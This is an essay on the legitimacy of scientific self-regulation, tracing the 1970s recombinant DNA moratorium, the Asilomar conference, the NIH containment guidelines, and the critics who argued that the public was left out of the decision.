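# Should scientists govern their own hazardous research? Objections to the legitimacy of self-regulation, from recombinant DNA to AI

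## How biologists came to set the rules for their own research, 1973–1976

Self-regulation in science means that researchers write the safety rules for their own work and largely enforce them. The best-known case concerns recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. Biologists first made it in the early 1970s. In 1974 eleven American scientists asked colleagues everywhere to join them in halting certain recombinant DNA experiments. In February 1975 an international group, mostly molecular biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast, and agreed on terms for resuming the experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that paid for most of the work, issued detailed guidelines in June 1976. People have disputed ever since whether the biologists had any right to settle the matter largely among themselves. Clark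 (2025) observes in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* that people invoke Asilomar whenever a powerful new technology appears, from gene editing to artificial intelligence.

### The technique and the feared accident

The method depends on restriction enzymes, proteins that cut DNA at particular points in its sequence. In 1972 a doctoral student in Herbert Boyer's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, isolated one called EcoRI. Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford, then found that EcoRI leaves "sticky" ends, which cling to any other DNA the same enzyme has cut.

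*A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) describes how researchers use such ends to join two pieces of DNA. One piece carries the genes of interest. The other is a vector, a small piece of DNA that a cell will copy, such as a plasmid (a ring of DNA that bacteria carry apart from their chromosome) or the DNA of a virus that infects bacteria. The researcher cuts both and mixes them, the ends pair up, and a second enzyme seals the joints. The researcher then puts the combined molecule into a host cell, usually a bacterium, which copies the foreign genes as it multiplies.

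The worry arose because the preferred host was *Escherichia coli*. Biologists knew the species better than any other and could grow it cheaply, but many strains live in the human gut, and bacteria pass plasmids to one another. Laboratories used a strain called K-12, which does not normally settle in the bowel but can survive the trip through it. A laboratory worker might swallow some K-12, and the K-12 might pass its plasmid to the *E. coli* already living in that person's intestine. If the plasmid carried genes for resistance to antibiotics, or part of a virus that causes tumors in animals, ordinary gut bacteria would then carry them too and could spread them from person to person. There were few data on the hazards in 1974, but by 1977 Singer could report that with well-chosen plasmids such transfers were usually too rare to detect in laboratory tests.

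Laboratory habits made the accident easier to imagine. Many newcomers to the field had trained as biochemists and had little practice handling germs. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Fredrickson (1991), who directed NIH when it issued the guidelines, recalls researchers sucking cultures into glass pipettes by mouth, with only a cotton plug as a barrier.

The first specific alarm came in 1971, over an experiment planned by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford. Berg wanted to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, and his group was considering putting SV40 genes into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed the *E. coli* work. Nobody knew what SV40 would do inside a gut bacterium, although the evidence on the virus was fairly reassuring.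 It had contaminated early polio vaccine, and the several million people who received that vaccine showed no known change in their cancer rate.

### The moratorium

The wider alarm began at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids, a private scientific meeting in New Hampshire from June 11 to 15, 1973. Boyer described how EcoRI could splice DNA from different sources and reported that two plasmids, each with resistance to a different antibiotic, had already been joined. Someone in the audience remarked that scientists could now combine any DNA. Two younger scientists asked the chairs, Maxine Singer of NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, for time to discuss the dangers. The chairs set aside half an hour on the last morning, when many participants had left.

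Those who remained voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government on science. In their draft, Singer and Soll (1973) warned that some hybrid molecules were "potentially hazardous to both laboratory workers and the public" and requested a study committee. Publishing the letter had less support, with only a slim majority of the participants in favor, according to Peterson's (2010) case study for teaching ethics, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*. The letter appeared in the journal *Science* that September.

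The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered a handful of colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for one day in April 1974. Some were ready to call for a halt to a wide range of experiments. Others thought that even suggesting a halt infringed on a scientist's right to choose what to study. They had almost no precedent; the nearest was a 1940 agreement among physicists to withhold publications that might help Germany and its allies build an atomic bomb.

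What they settled on was a moratorium, an agreed temporary halt, and a narrow one. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter that *Science* published on July 26, asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment:

- making new plasmids that could give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to produce toxins, that those bacteria did not already have, or that combined resistances in ways unknown in nature;
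- joining DNA from tumor viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other viral DNA that can copy itself.

They asked colleagues to "carefully weigh" a much larger class of work, the joining of ordinary animal DNA to bacterial plasmids, but did not ask them to stop it. They also asked the director of NIH to consider setting up an advisory committee to study the hazards and write guidelines. Finally, they called for an international meeting "of involved scientists" early in 1975, and that wording largely determined who attended.

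The eleven signers acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk." They were also asking for a sacrifice they would share, since Boyer and Stanley Cohen, the two men who had done most to make the technique work, both signed. No law or penalty enforced the request, but everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Some institutions reinforced it. In Britain the Medical Research Council, the main public funder, in effect banned the listed experiments, and one company that sold restriction enzymes shipped them with a notice that buyers must not use them for such work.

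### The terms agreed at Asilomar

The Asilomar conference ran from February 24 to 27, 1975. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, lists 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the press. The organizers had chosen the guests themselves, which became one of the main complaints against the meeting. On the last morning, the participants debated a statement that the organizers had written overnight and adopted it by a show of hands, with four or five opposed.

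The published version is Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. Its central idea is containment, meaning anything that keeps an altered organism from escaping the laboratory and multiplying. The organizers recommended that scientists build containment into the design of every experiment and match its strictness to the estimated risk. They sorted experiments into minimal, low, moderate and high risk and described the precautions for each. They also listed a few kinds of experiments that should not be done yet, including those using DNA from highly dangerous germs, genes for toxins, or cultures of more than ten liters that could make harmful products.

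Berg later said that grading the risks turned the debate around, because the participants no longer had to choose between a ban and no ban. Grading also allowed much of the research that the moratorium had stopped. A biologist could again join animal-virus DNA to a bacterial plasmid, provided that the laboratory met the moderate-risk standard and the bacteria and plasmid grew poorly outside it. But few such bacteria and plasmids existed yet, and the grades were based on very little evidence. Berg and colleagues called the grades "interim assignments" and admitted that nobody knew whether foreign DNA would help or hinder a bacterium's survival in nature.

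### The NIH guidelines

Several months before Asilomar, NIH had set up the committee requested in the 1974 letter, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC). The RAC first met the day after the conference closed and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. Turning the four-page statement into working rules took another sixteen months. In the summer of 1975 the RAC produced a draft that many biologists thought weaker than the Asilomar terms. Berg was among the critics, and 48 biologists signed a joint protest. The committee tightened the draft in December.

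Fredrickson then sent the RAC's text to a second committee, most of whose members were not molecular biologists. The committee included two ethicists, a federal judge and two college students, and the public could speak at its February 1976 hearing. The RAC itself remained a committee of experts. Of the fourteen members Singer lists for July 1976, one taught at a school of public affairs and the rest were scientists or physicians.

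NIH released the guidelines (NIH, 1976) on June 23, the same day that the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on recombinant DNA research. The guidelines combined two kinds of containment, each with its own scale. Physical containment covers the room, the equipment and the workers' habits, while biological containment means choosing or weakening an organism so that it is unlikely to survive an escape.

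| Level | What it meant |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard good practice in a microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Extra precautions, such as avoiding fine sprays of culture |
| P3 | Safety cabinets, and air pressure kept below that of the surrounding building |
| P4 | Maximum isolation, with airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving |
| EK1 | Ordinary *E. coli* K-12 with existing vectors |
| EK2 | A weakened system in which about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory |
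| EK3 | An EK2 system whose weakness tests in animals had confirmed |

Every experiment with *E. coli* needed a level from both scales. For a biologist who wanted to copy a gene from a hen, the easiest way was to chop up all of the hen's DNA and put the fragments into bacteria at random, which biologists call a "shotgun" experiment. This required P3 and EK2, since nobody knew what else was in the mixture. If the biologist first purified the desired fragment until it made up at least 99 percent of the DNA, and had evidence that it contained no harmful genes, the requirement dropped to either P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. A biologist who had begun with a shotgun experiment could move to P2 and EK1 after isolating a single line of bacteria with the wanted gene and showing in detail that it was harmless.

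The same experiment with monkey DNA required P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3, because primate tissue seemed more likely to harbor viruses that infect people. Few P4 laboratories existed, and no one had yet submitted an EK3 system for approval, so the rule came close to a ban for most biologists.

The guidelines were in several respects stricter than the Asilomar terms, as NIH pointed out at the time. The animal-virus work that Asilomar had allowed at moderate risk now required the same containment levels as work with monkey DNA. The guidelines also forbade more experiments, including the deliberate release of any recombinant organism into the environment and the transfer of drug resistance to microbes that do not acquire it naturally, where this could compromise a drug's usefulness. Still, the numbered containment levels were based on guesses. Singer, who had helped to organize Asilomar, described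 the hazards as "conjectural and speculative," and this was the stated reason for starting with strict rules and relaxing them only as evidence came in.

### Who had to obey

NIH could withhold funds from scientists who did not comply, but it had no legal authority over laboratories in general. Peterson recounts that government lawyers warned it that it could not issue "rules" in the legal sense. Grant applicants had to estimate the hazard of the proposed work and state the containment. A committee at the applicant's own institution had to certify the facilities, and the NIH panels that judged the application's scientific merit also reviewed the safety plan. Day-to-day responsibility stayed with the scientist in charge of the experiment. The Asilomar participants had given little thought to compliance. Berg and colleagues reported that the draft's section on monitoring it had gone undiscussed,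 so they left that section out of the final statement and attached a model of their own.

Funding also limited the guidelines' reach. By January 1977 the National Science Foundation, the Department of Defense and two other federal agencies had said they would apply the guidelines to research they paid for. A drug company spending its own money could ignore them, though most companies chose to comply, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing written for Congress. The gap was small in 1976, when NIH paid for the great majority of projects, but the Asilomar organizers had warned that serious problems might arise once industry used the technique on a large scale.

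### What "legitimate" means here, and three memories of Asilomar

Much of the later argument is about legitimacy. A decision is legitimate when the people it affects have good reason to accept it as rightfully made, even if they dislike it. Whether they actually accept it is a separate question, since people sometimes put up with a decision that nobody had the right to make, or resist a fair one.

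Political theorists distinguish input legitimacy, which comes from who took part in a decision, from output legitimacy, which comes from how well the decision turns out. Suppose an apartment building needs a new boiler. If all the residents meet and vote on one, the choice has input legitimacy, even if the boiler turns out to be a poor one. If a resident who is a heating engineer picks one without asking anybody, and it heats the building well for twenty years, the choice has output legitimacy, though the neighbors may still feel that someone should have asked them.

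The biologists of 1974 and 1975 wanted to do the research whose risks they were judging, and nobody yet knew whether it was dangerous. People remember what they did in incompatible ways. Luis Campos, a historian of science at Rice University, described three of these memories when he opened a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, according to Clark's report. Some people remember the 1975 conference as a model of self-government and ethical responsibility, in which researchers held back their own work before anyone was harmed. Others, many of them scientists, remember a needless disruption that cast doubt on good research over undemonstrated dangers. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, was already calling for an end to the moratorium on the second day at Asilomar. Still others remember an elitist and self-serving attempt to escape outside regulation, by people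 who drew up their own guest list and then helped write the rules they would work under.

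## The case for letting scientists govern hazardous research themselves

Paul Berg, who chaired the Asilomar organizing committee, remembered the conference as a success for responsible self-government. His 2004 essay for the Nobel Prize website, *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, put the public's trust first among the scientists' gains. Berg thought people believed the warning because it came from researchers who "had every incentive to be left free to pursue their dream." David Baltimore, for example, set aside polio studies that used the new technique. Berg began a 2008 retrospective in *Nature* by pointing out that scientists had raised the alarm, rather than politicians, religious groups or journalists.

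Berg was less sure of this at the time. By March 1977 Cambridge had held its hearings and members of Congress were proposing bills. *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a history in the magazine Distillations, describes a television interview that month in which Berg was asked whether he had regrets. He said that speaking out had been right in its time and place, but that he did not know what he would say if he had to do it over again. He also told a senator that the whole exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous" for him and many colleagues. There is little sign in 1977 of the trust that Berg described in 2004. It fits the later decades better, when the fears had faded and the technique was producing medicines.

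Berg, Maxine Singer and Baltimore also made more specific arguments, which do not depend on how popular the biologists were.

### Who could see the hazard

Roger Dworkin, a law professor who spoke at Asilomar, gave a reason for relying on specialists. He wrote in *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting* that legal institutions necessarily learn of a scientific development only after it has happened and become public. Even people in the field had little warning. Baltimore said in an interview for *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that the new methods had completely surprised him and that he knew of nobody who had predicted them.

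Berg also heard about planned experiments that a government inspector would not have heard about, because scientists telephoned him for materials. They described what he called "some kind of horror experiment." When Berg asked whether they had thought about the dangers, he found that they had not, according to Distillations.

But scientists who know which experiments are coming may not know what those experiments will do. To judge whether an altered gut bacterium could start an epidemic, a person needed to know some bacteriology, virology and epidemiology, and few of the molecular biologists knew all three. Fredrickson recounts that on the second day at Asilomar, Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with outbreaks of intestinal disease, asked the panel on plasmids which of its members had experience with organisms that cause epidemics. The members admitted, rather sheepishly,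 that they probably all had too little.

Robert Pollack, whose telephone call to Berg began the affair, explained why he had been the one to worry. He worked among people who used the technology but did not need it, so he could object "without threatening my own career." Had he been using it, he thought, he would probably have found a reason not to worry. Grace reports that Berg was struck by how readily scientists saw risks in their colleagues' experiments and how rarely they saw them in their own. The early warning therefore came from someone who was close enough to understand the experiment but had no stake in doing it. This is a better reason to make it easy for such people to object than to let those planning the experiments decide what happens afterward.

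### Speed, and agreement across borders

Thirteen months passed between Herbert Boyer's talk in New Hampshire and the published moratorium, and another seven before the biologists agreed on terms for resuming the research. Berg thought this speed mattered politically because it let the scientists settle the issue before a permanent opposition could form.

The biologists moved fast once they had decided to act, but they took about three years to decide, counting from Pollack's call in June 1971. Berg organized a meeting on laboratory hazards in January 1973, also at Asilomar, where about 100 scientists discussed tumor viruses, but Fredrickson notes that the published proceedings do not mention recombinant DNA. Before anyone called for a halt, a student in Berg's own laboratory had worked with Boyer and Stanley Cohen, without Berg's knowledge, on putting frog genes into *E. coli*.

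The case for scientists is stronger where several countries are involved. No body can make countries follow guidelines, as Baltimore (2017) pointed out in *Asilomar*, a talk looking back on the conference. Scientists used the international network they already had. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) traces the role of the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), a private association of leading researchers. Two months before the moratorium was published, an American signer presented it at an EMBO workshop in Belgium and met general agreement. In February 1976, EMBO's advisory committee recommended the forthcoming NIH guidelines as a framework for Western Europe. Its members saw no need for separate European guidelines, since everyone was guessing about the risks.

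The same network later helped loosen the rules. Some Europeans had suspected from the start that the Americans were creating a "closed shop" by exploiting the technique while a moratorium held everyone else back. EMBO's committee treated the NIH rules as an upper limit on strictness, and its chairman told NIH that tightening them further would be unwarranted. In late 1977 the committee and the French authorities approved an experiment with virus DNA at P3 containment, when American rules still required P4. EMBO's representative then argued for relaxation at the NIH hearings, and *The New York Times* reported that Europeans were already doing work that the rules barred in the United States. Within weeks a joint workshop recommended lower containment for most viruses, and NIH largely adopted the advice in December 1978.

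Researchers who fear falling behind a rival country have a reason to want the looser rule whatever the evidence, though the workshop's scientific case may well have been sound. The network also did not reach everywhere. Berg said that everyone observed the moratorium, but Baltimore excepted the Soviet Union.

### Why researchers obeyed

Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016) argue in *Self-Regulation of Science* that scientists' engagement made four decades of successful self-regulation possible. In most workplaces, people follow a safety rule more willingly when it comes from colleagues who know the job. The moratorium is the most impressive evidence, since many scientists who followed it disagreed with it.

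However, most of them had no hand in writing it. Eleven Americans did, and respect for those eleven probably explains their compliance better than any sense of authorship. Grace notes that the signers also kept the list of experiments short, partly to make it easier for others to accept. The NIH guidelines are a poorer test, because university biologists had grants to lose. Companies did not, but Berg told Grace that industry conformed more than almost any academic center. He explained that the companies' plants stood in the middle of towns, where neighbors who learned that a plant was ignoring the guidelines might have picketed it until it closed, a reason that has little to do with who wrote the rules.

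Outside pressure also affected the vote at Asilomar, where the biologists knew that courts and legislators might restrain them if they didn't restrain themselves. On the last evening, Dworkin and other lawyers explained that scientists and their institutions might have to pay damages if anyone was harmed. Some of the scientists "blanched," Berg recalled, and people who had wanted simply to carry on accepted that they had to recommend something. Sydney Brenner, the British member of the organizing committee, had been warning that doing nothing would look self-serving and bring in the government.

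Control by scientists also allowed the rules to change quickly. NIH could relax the guidelines, Baltimore said, "because they were not law and were judged by scientists." By January 1980 it had moved nearly all recombinant DNA experiments to its lowest level of concern. In *The recombinant DNA controversy*, Berg and Singer (1995) recommended this approach more widely, complaining that governments sometimes regulate an environmental hazard only after it has done dramatic damage, and sometimes keep strict rules after learning that the risk is minimal.

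Scientists' readiness to relax their own rules is a strength when a fear turns out to be exaggerated. Nobody knows whether the same people would have tightened the rules as readily if the evidence had pointed to greater danger. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) did tighten its draft in 1975, but in response to protests from other biologists, not new evidence of danger.

### A narrow agenda

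Baltimore opened the conference by ruling out two subjects, the genetic engineering of people and biological weapons. Berg and Singer called the choice "deliberate." Time was short, and they thought it premature to discuss applications that were still speculative. That left the question of which experiments need which precautions, which biologists could hope to answer in three and a half days. A nonscientist who had attended in 1975 later brought many of the leaders back to Asilomar, along with historians, ethicists and officials. The group concluded that the original meeting had succeeded only because its organizers had narrowed the questions, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015).

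The explanation works better for human genetic engineering than for weapons. The conference's own working group on plasmids thought military use might be the greatest hazard, and it urged an international treaty to forbid it. Berg gave Grace a plainer reason for the omission, which was that the participants felt they had no control over germ warfare. They had agreed about the part of the problem that laboratory rules could fix. After the Soviet Union fell, it emerged that its weapons scientists had used recombinant DNA techniques.

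Berg and Baltimore both acknowledged limits to the method. Berg expected an Asilomar-style meeting on embryonic stem cells or genetically modified crops to end in acrimony, because people disagree about those on ethical and religious grounds and often have money at stake. Compromise there, he wrote, might be possible only "by political means, where majority rule prevails." Baltimore said that today's questions about embryos and gene alteration "are not scientists' questions uniquely" and need more public involvement. So the Asilomar organizers' case for expert control covers technical questions of safety but not what society should do with the results.

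### No accident happened

Recombinant DNA research never caused the feared epidemics. Berg wrote that scientists had done "hundreds of millions of experiments" over thirty years without an incident, and that those who had seen no risk at all turned out to be right. For anyone who judges a decision by its results, this record looks like the best argument for what the biologists did.

A clean safety record does not by itself show that self-regulation worked. If the experiments were never dangerous, the record would have been just as clean under bad rules or no rules.

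Several facts suggest that the danger was small to begin with. Most of those hundreds of millions of experiments took place after NIH had relaxed its rules, and no wave of accidents followed. Biologists also discovered that organisms exchange DNA in nature all the time. EMBO sponsored a direct test with polyoma, a mouse virus, in which researchers joined the virus's DNA to other DNA and measured how well the products infected mouse cells. Cassata and de Chadarevian report that none was as infective as the viral DNA alone, and most were much less so.

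Even the safeguards were weaker than people believed. The guidelines relied on crippled bacteria that were supposed to die outside the laboratory for lack of a nutrient. George Church, a geneticist at Harvard, told Grace that his group later mixed such strains with broken-open wild *E. coli*, and the crippled bacteria survived on what spilled out. If any escaped and survived in the 1970s, nobody noticed any harm.

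The qualification "nobody noticed" is necessary. A passage from Berg's 2008 essay, quoted in *Asilomar '75* (2008), uses the careful phrase "without reported incident." Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, pointed out that the scientists at Asilomar had no surveillance programs to show whether laboratory workers were catching what they worked with. A few extra illnesses could have gone unnoticed, though an epidemic would have been hard to miss. Engineered organisms can also behave in ways their makers don't expect. Church gave Grace the example of a mousepox virus with an added immune-system gene, which researchers expected to be milder but was in fact more harmful.

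Caution can be reasonable even if the risk turns out to be low. Berg told Grace that members of his committee thought the experiments probably carried little or no risk, but that none could say the risk was zero. Bernard Davis, a bacteriologist at Harvard, made a good argument against the concern in a letter to Berg in September 1974. He wrote that new combinations of DNA must arise constantly in nature, including in the human gut, and would already be common if they gave bacteria an advantage, so only laboratory workers had much to fear. Davis was largely right, but few measurements existed at the time to confirm it. Grace finds that scientists still disagree about whether the biologists should have known better, and tentatively sides with the majority who thought the concern worth acting on.

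Grace then asks what would have happened if the danger had been real. Suppose organisms escape about once a month and better precautions halve the rate. The precautions would prevent half the cases if the organism caused a brief stomach ache, but would delay the disaster by only about a month if it would destroy civilization. Grace thinks Asilomar's precautions would have helped somewhat, but perhaps not enough to matter in the worst cases.

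If the experiments had looked much more dangerous to the scientists, they could have moved many of them into higher risk classes. They had already shown that they would defer a few. It is much less certain that they would have shut down a large part of their field. Many wanted above all to avoid outside regulation, and a minority believed on principle that nobody should restrain science. The moratorium delayed their work for months, which is weak evidence that they would have given it up.

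Public health would probably have been much the same without the conference, but Grace credits it with better laboratory habits. Experienced microbiologists had been horrified to see students pour gallons of live culture down the drain, and the guidelines forced newcomers to learn safer methods, which also protected people working with natural germs. Grace counts avoiding federal regulation as a success for the scientists, but adds that it was a success for society only if scientists regulate such work better than governments do, which is the point in dispute. Grace's account of the benefits also relies on interviews with Berg and Baltimore, who had helped run the conference forty years earlier.

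### Watson and the case against the alarm

Some biologists thought their colleagues had been far too cautious. James Watson had suggested that the 1974 letter announce a follow-up meeting, hoping to keep the delay short. He soon called himself a "jackass" for signing the letter. In 1977 he wrote that the affair was "hopelessly overblown" and compared it to the rush to build fallout shelters in the early 1960s, according to Distillations. Philip Abelson, the editor of *Science*, worried that the debate would upset the public needlessly and lead to restrictions on all research. At the conference, Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate in genetics, feared that the proposed precautions would become law.

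Events support part of Watson's complaint. The hazards were close to imaginary, and politicians did respond, with sixteen bills in Congress by 1978. Watson later said that he had spent a couple of years thinking about regulations instead of science. But his complaint assumes that the public would have stayed calm if the scientists had kept quiet. The technique was spreading quickly, and some biologists were already worried enough to talk. If outsiders had discovered the concern themselves, the scientists would have had to explain their silence as well. Baltimore said in old age that "things would have been a lot worse had we not done what we did." Neither man could prove his view, though Congress never passed a law and the worst restrictions lasted only a few years.

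Watson's rule was riskier than the one he rejected. In 1979 he wrote that he would not "spend a penny" to find out whether recombinant DNA could create new diseases. Sociologists quoted by Grace took him to mean that scientists should go ahead until something goes badly wrong, because that is how people learn. This is sensible when a mistake can be undone, but not when it could release an organism that spreads from person to person.

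The critics also objected to a few eminent people making decisions for everyone else. Berg had picked both the moratorium committee and the final guest list for Asilomar. The organizers at first planned to allow no vote on their statement "because we thought we would be voted down," one of them later admitted. When Brenner asked for a vote, they won easily, but Stanley Cohen did not think people had voted freely. He recalled "almost religious fervor" and said that "people who had contrary positions were afraid to say so." He voted against letting the organizers write up a consensus after the meeting. Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist who favored more caution, complained that the published report differed significantly from the draft participants had voted on.

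No one can know how many people Cohen's description fits. People voting by show of hands in front of the field's most powerful figures may have agreed or may have been afraid, and Cohen had his own reasons to dislike the outcome. But "self-regulation" is a misleading word for what he described. Berg and Baltimore were regulating themselves insofar as they restricted their own experiments, but they were also restricting those of thousands of biologists who had not chosen them, and whom the funding agencies could then hold to the result. Expertise alone could not justify that to Watson or Cohen, who had as much of it as the organizers did. Watson and Cohen wanted to leave the decision to individual scientists, so they responded to the elite's lack of a mandate by seeking fewer rules, with no larger role for the public.

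## The objection that the public had no say

Other critics drew the opposite lesson from the organizers' lack of a mandate and thought the decision belonged to the public. On the third morning at Asilomar, participants received copies of an open letter from the Genetic Engineering Group of Science for the People, an organization of radical scientists. In that letter, *Open Letter to the Asilomar Conference on Hazards of Recombinant DNA* (1975), Ausubel, Beckwith and colleagues wrote that such decisions "must not be made without public participation." They did not believe that molecular biologists were "capable of wisely regulating this development alone," and they wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had ways to take part. Fredrickson, who quotes the letter, adds that the conference never formally discussed it.

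### Who made the objection

The eight people who signed the letter on the public's behalf included bacterial geneticists and molecular biologists. One of them, Jonathan Beckwith, had led the team that first isolated a gene, in 1969. In *Science for the People* (2018), Schmalzer, Chard and Botelho trace the organization to a group of physicists who proposed in 1968 that their professional society be allowed to oppose the Vietnam War. The society's members voted the proposal down, and some of its supporters founded their own group the next year. It grew to more than a dozen chapters, most on or near university campuses, and lasted until 1989. Its members argued that scientific work always serves somebody's political and economic interests, so scientists could not present themselves as neutral experts.

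Science for the People was also unelected, and its membership was mostly white and male. But the signers wanted to postpone the decision until other people could take part, rather than make it themselves.

Kostia Bergman, a microbiologist who signed the letter, recalled in a 1985 issue of the group's magazine, Science for the People, that the appeal to Asilomar was one of three projects. Members were most excited by another, an attempt to organize the technicians, janitors and bottle-washers in the biology department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The senior scientists who employed these workers quickly confronted the organizers, making them feel that they might soon be "out of the club." A technician was due to present the workers' finished safety survey at a national meeting but was prevented from going.

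Soon after the Asilomar conference, Senator Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts charged that the scientists had made public policy in private. He held a first hearing on the new genetics two months after the conference, according to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, a 1977 article on the dispute.

Erwin Chargaff, a retired biochemist at Columbia University, objected to the research itself as well as the procedure. In a 1976 letter to *Science*, "On the Dangers of Genetic Meddling," he mocked Dr. Frankenstein's "little biological monsters" (quoted in a later law article by Fogelman). He also asked whether anyone had the right to "counteract, irreversibly, the evolutionary wisdom of millions of years" to satisfy a few scientists' ambition and curiosity. Stanley Cohen replied in *Time* that this evolutionary wisdom had also produced bubonic plague, smallpox and cancer, and that people had interfered with nature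 for centuries by breeding animals and using vaccines.

Cohen's reply refutes the idea that nature arranges genes for human benefit, but it does not address Chargaff's complaint that a few people would satisfy their curiosity while everyone else shared a danger that nobody could undo. Chargaff's position was also more radical than Kennedy's or the open letter's, because if it is wrong to cross the barriers between species, a majority vote would not make it right.

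### The argument from imposed risk

Most of the critics were making a narrower argument, which has four steps:

1. An accident with recombinant DNA could harm people outside the laboratory, who had not agreed to run that risk.
2. People have a right to some part in deciding whether others may impose a serious risk on them.
3. The people outside the laboratory had no part in deciding that the experiments could resume.
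4. The decision therefore lacked rightful authority, even if it was wise.

This objection concerns input legitimacy, or whether the public had a say in the decision, so the later safety record does not answer it. Similarly, a surgeon who operates on a conscious adult without asking has done wrong even if the patient recovers.

Science for the People made the argument in most detail in a position paper included in the U.S. House of Representatives hearings volume *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977). The group argued that if an experiment endangers only the people in the laboratory, the safety procedures need to satisfy only those workers, but if it endangers the public as a whole, "the decision to proceed must be a public one." It compared recombinant DNA research with medical experiments on people, where scientists already accepted limits, and cited the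 Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The group said it did not deny anyone's right to ask questions and look for answers, only the right "to create hazards in the process."

Biologists could not easily deny that outsiders were at risk, since Singer and Söll's letter had warned of hazards to the public. Critics sometimes got the danger wrong. Science for the People's *Gene Implantation* (1976) predicted that gut bacteria with a working insulin gene would swiftly kill anyone who carried them, but the digestive system breaks insulin down, which is why people with diabetes inject it. The objection does not depend on that example, because it requires only a serious possibility of harm, judged by what people knew in 1975, and biologists themselves had warned of one.

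If Bernard Davis was right in 1974 that only laboratory workers had much to fear, the objection would be weaker, but by Science for the People's own standard it would still stand, because those workers would have needed a say. The group complained that research directors had filled the meeting at Asilomar, and that the people who did the experiments and cleaned up after them had no place there. The failed campaign at MIT suggests that these workers could not easily have spoken up at their own institutions either.

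The claim that people have a right to take part in decisions about risk is harder to defend than it looks, because people impose risks on strangers all the time. Drivers don't ask permission from everyone on the road. Instead, the law usually requires them to take care and to pay for any harm they cause, and Dworkin warned the biologists that they too could have to pay damages. If every person at risk could veto an activity, hardly anything would be allowed. Some defenders of university research feared that citizen control in this case would set a precedent for any study that a neighbor found threatening.

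But compensation works badly for the accident people feared in 1975. A crash ends, and a court can usually work out who caused it, but Science for the People pointed out that escaped organisms would multiply and that nobody could find them all or stop them. No university laboratory could pay damages that matched the harm of an epidemic. When money cannot repair a loss afterward, people have a stronger claim to be heard beforehand. Drivers are also subject to traffic laws passed by elected governments, whereas no legislature had considered recombinant DNA by February 1975.

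A part in the decision must still mean something weaker than a veto, and the critics were inconsistent about how much weaker. The position paper says in its summary that "every citizen should have a vote," but a few lines later it asks for a political institution that would bring in "public representation." The group's practical requests were more modest. In a letter to the NIH committee drafting the guidelines, Science for the People asked that scientists seeking NIH money file a public statement of the possible effects on workers and surroundings. It also asked for local safety committees that included technicians, students, clerical workers and custodians, with guaranteed authority to restrict hazardous work. *Dealing With Experts*, a 1977 article in Science for the People, describes labor unions as another possible channel for public participation.

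The group also argued that taxpayers were entitled to a say because they paid for the research. This would give American voters a say in projects that NIH funded, but not in research that a drug company paid for itself. The argument from risk applies to both kinds of research, and it would also give a say to people in other countries, whom neither Congress nor any American city council represents.

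### Four lawyers and 134 scientists

Roger Dworkin, one of the few outsiders at the conference, had come to talk about the law. He counted 82 American and 52 foreign scientists, besides the organizers and staff, and four people whom the press called lawyers. Three of the four taught law. The fourth, Daniel Singer, practiced law in Washington. He was also vice president of a bioethics institute and the husband of Maxine Singer, one of the organizers.

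None of the four was there to represent the public. One of them recalled, in an article republished by the Genetic Literacy Project, that their job was to warn the scientists how severely society would punish them if a dangerous organism escaped.

Everyone knew the meeting was meant to decide whether to lift the moratorium and to propose rules, yet its timetable resembled that of an ordinary scientific conference. Sessions ran morning, afternoon and night, with researchers showing slides and asking one another technical questions. Apart from a short talk by the law professor Harold Green on Monday afternoon, the organizers set aside no time for policy until Wednesday night, the third evening. When participants raised policy questions earlier, the chairs ignored them or ruled them out of order. The exception, Dworkin noticed, was the repeated remark that it was crucial to avoid outside control.

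On Wednesday night, three of the lawyers had twenty minutes each to speak. Singer spoke about ethics and told the scientists that the public, which paid for the work, would have to have a say in it. Alexander Capron, of the University of Pennsylvania, described how government might regulate the research, and was the only speaker to criticize the participants for avoiding the policy questions they had come to settle. Dworkin then explained who might have to pay for an accident. A small group had been working late at night on the conference statement and, as far as Dworkin knew, never asked the lawyers for help.

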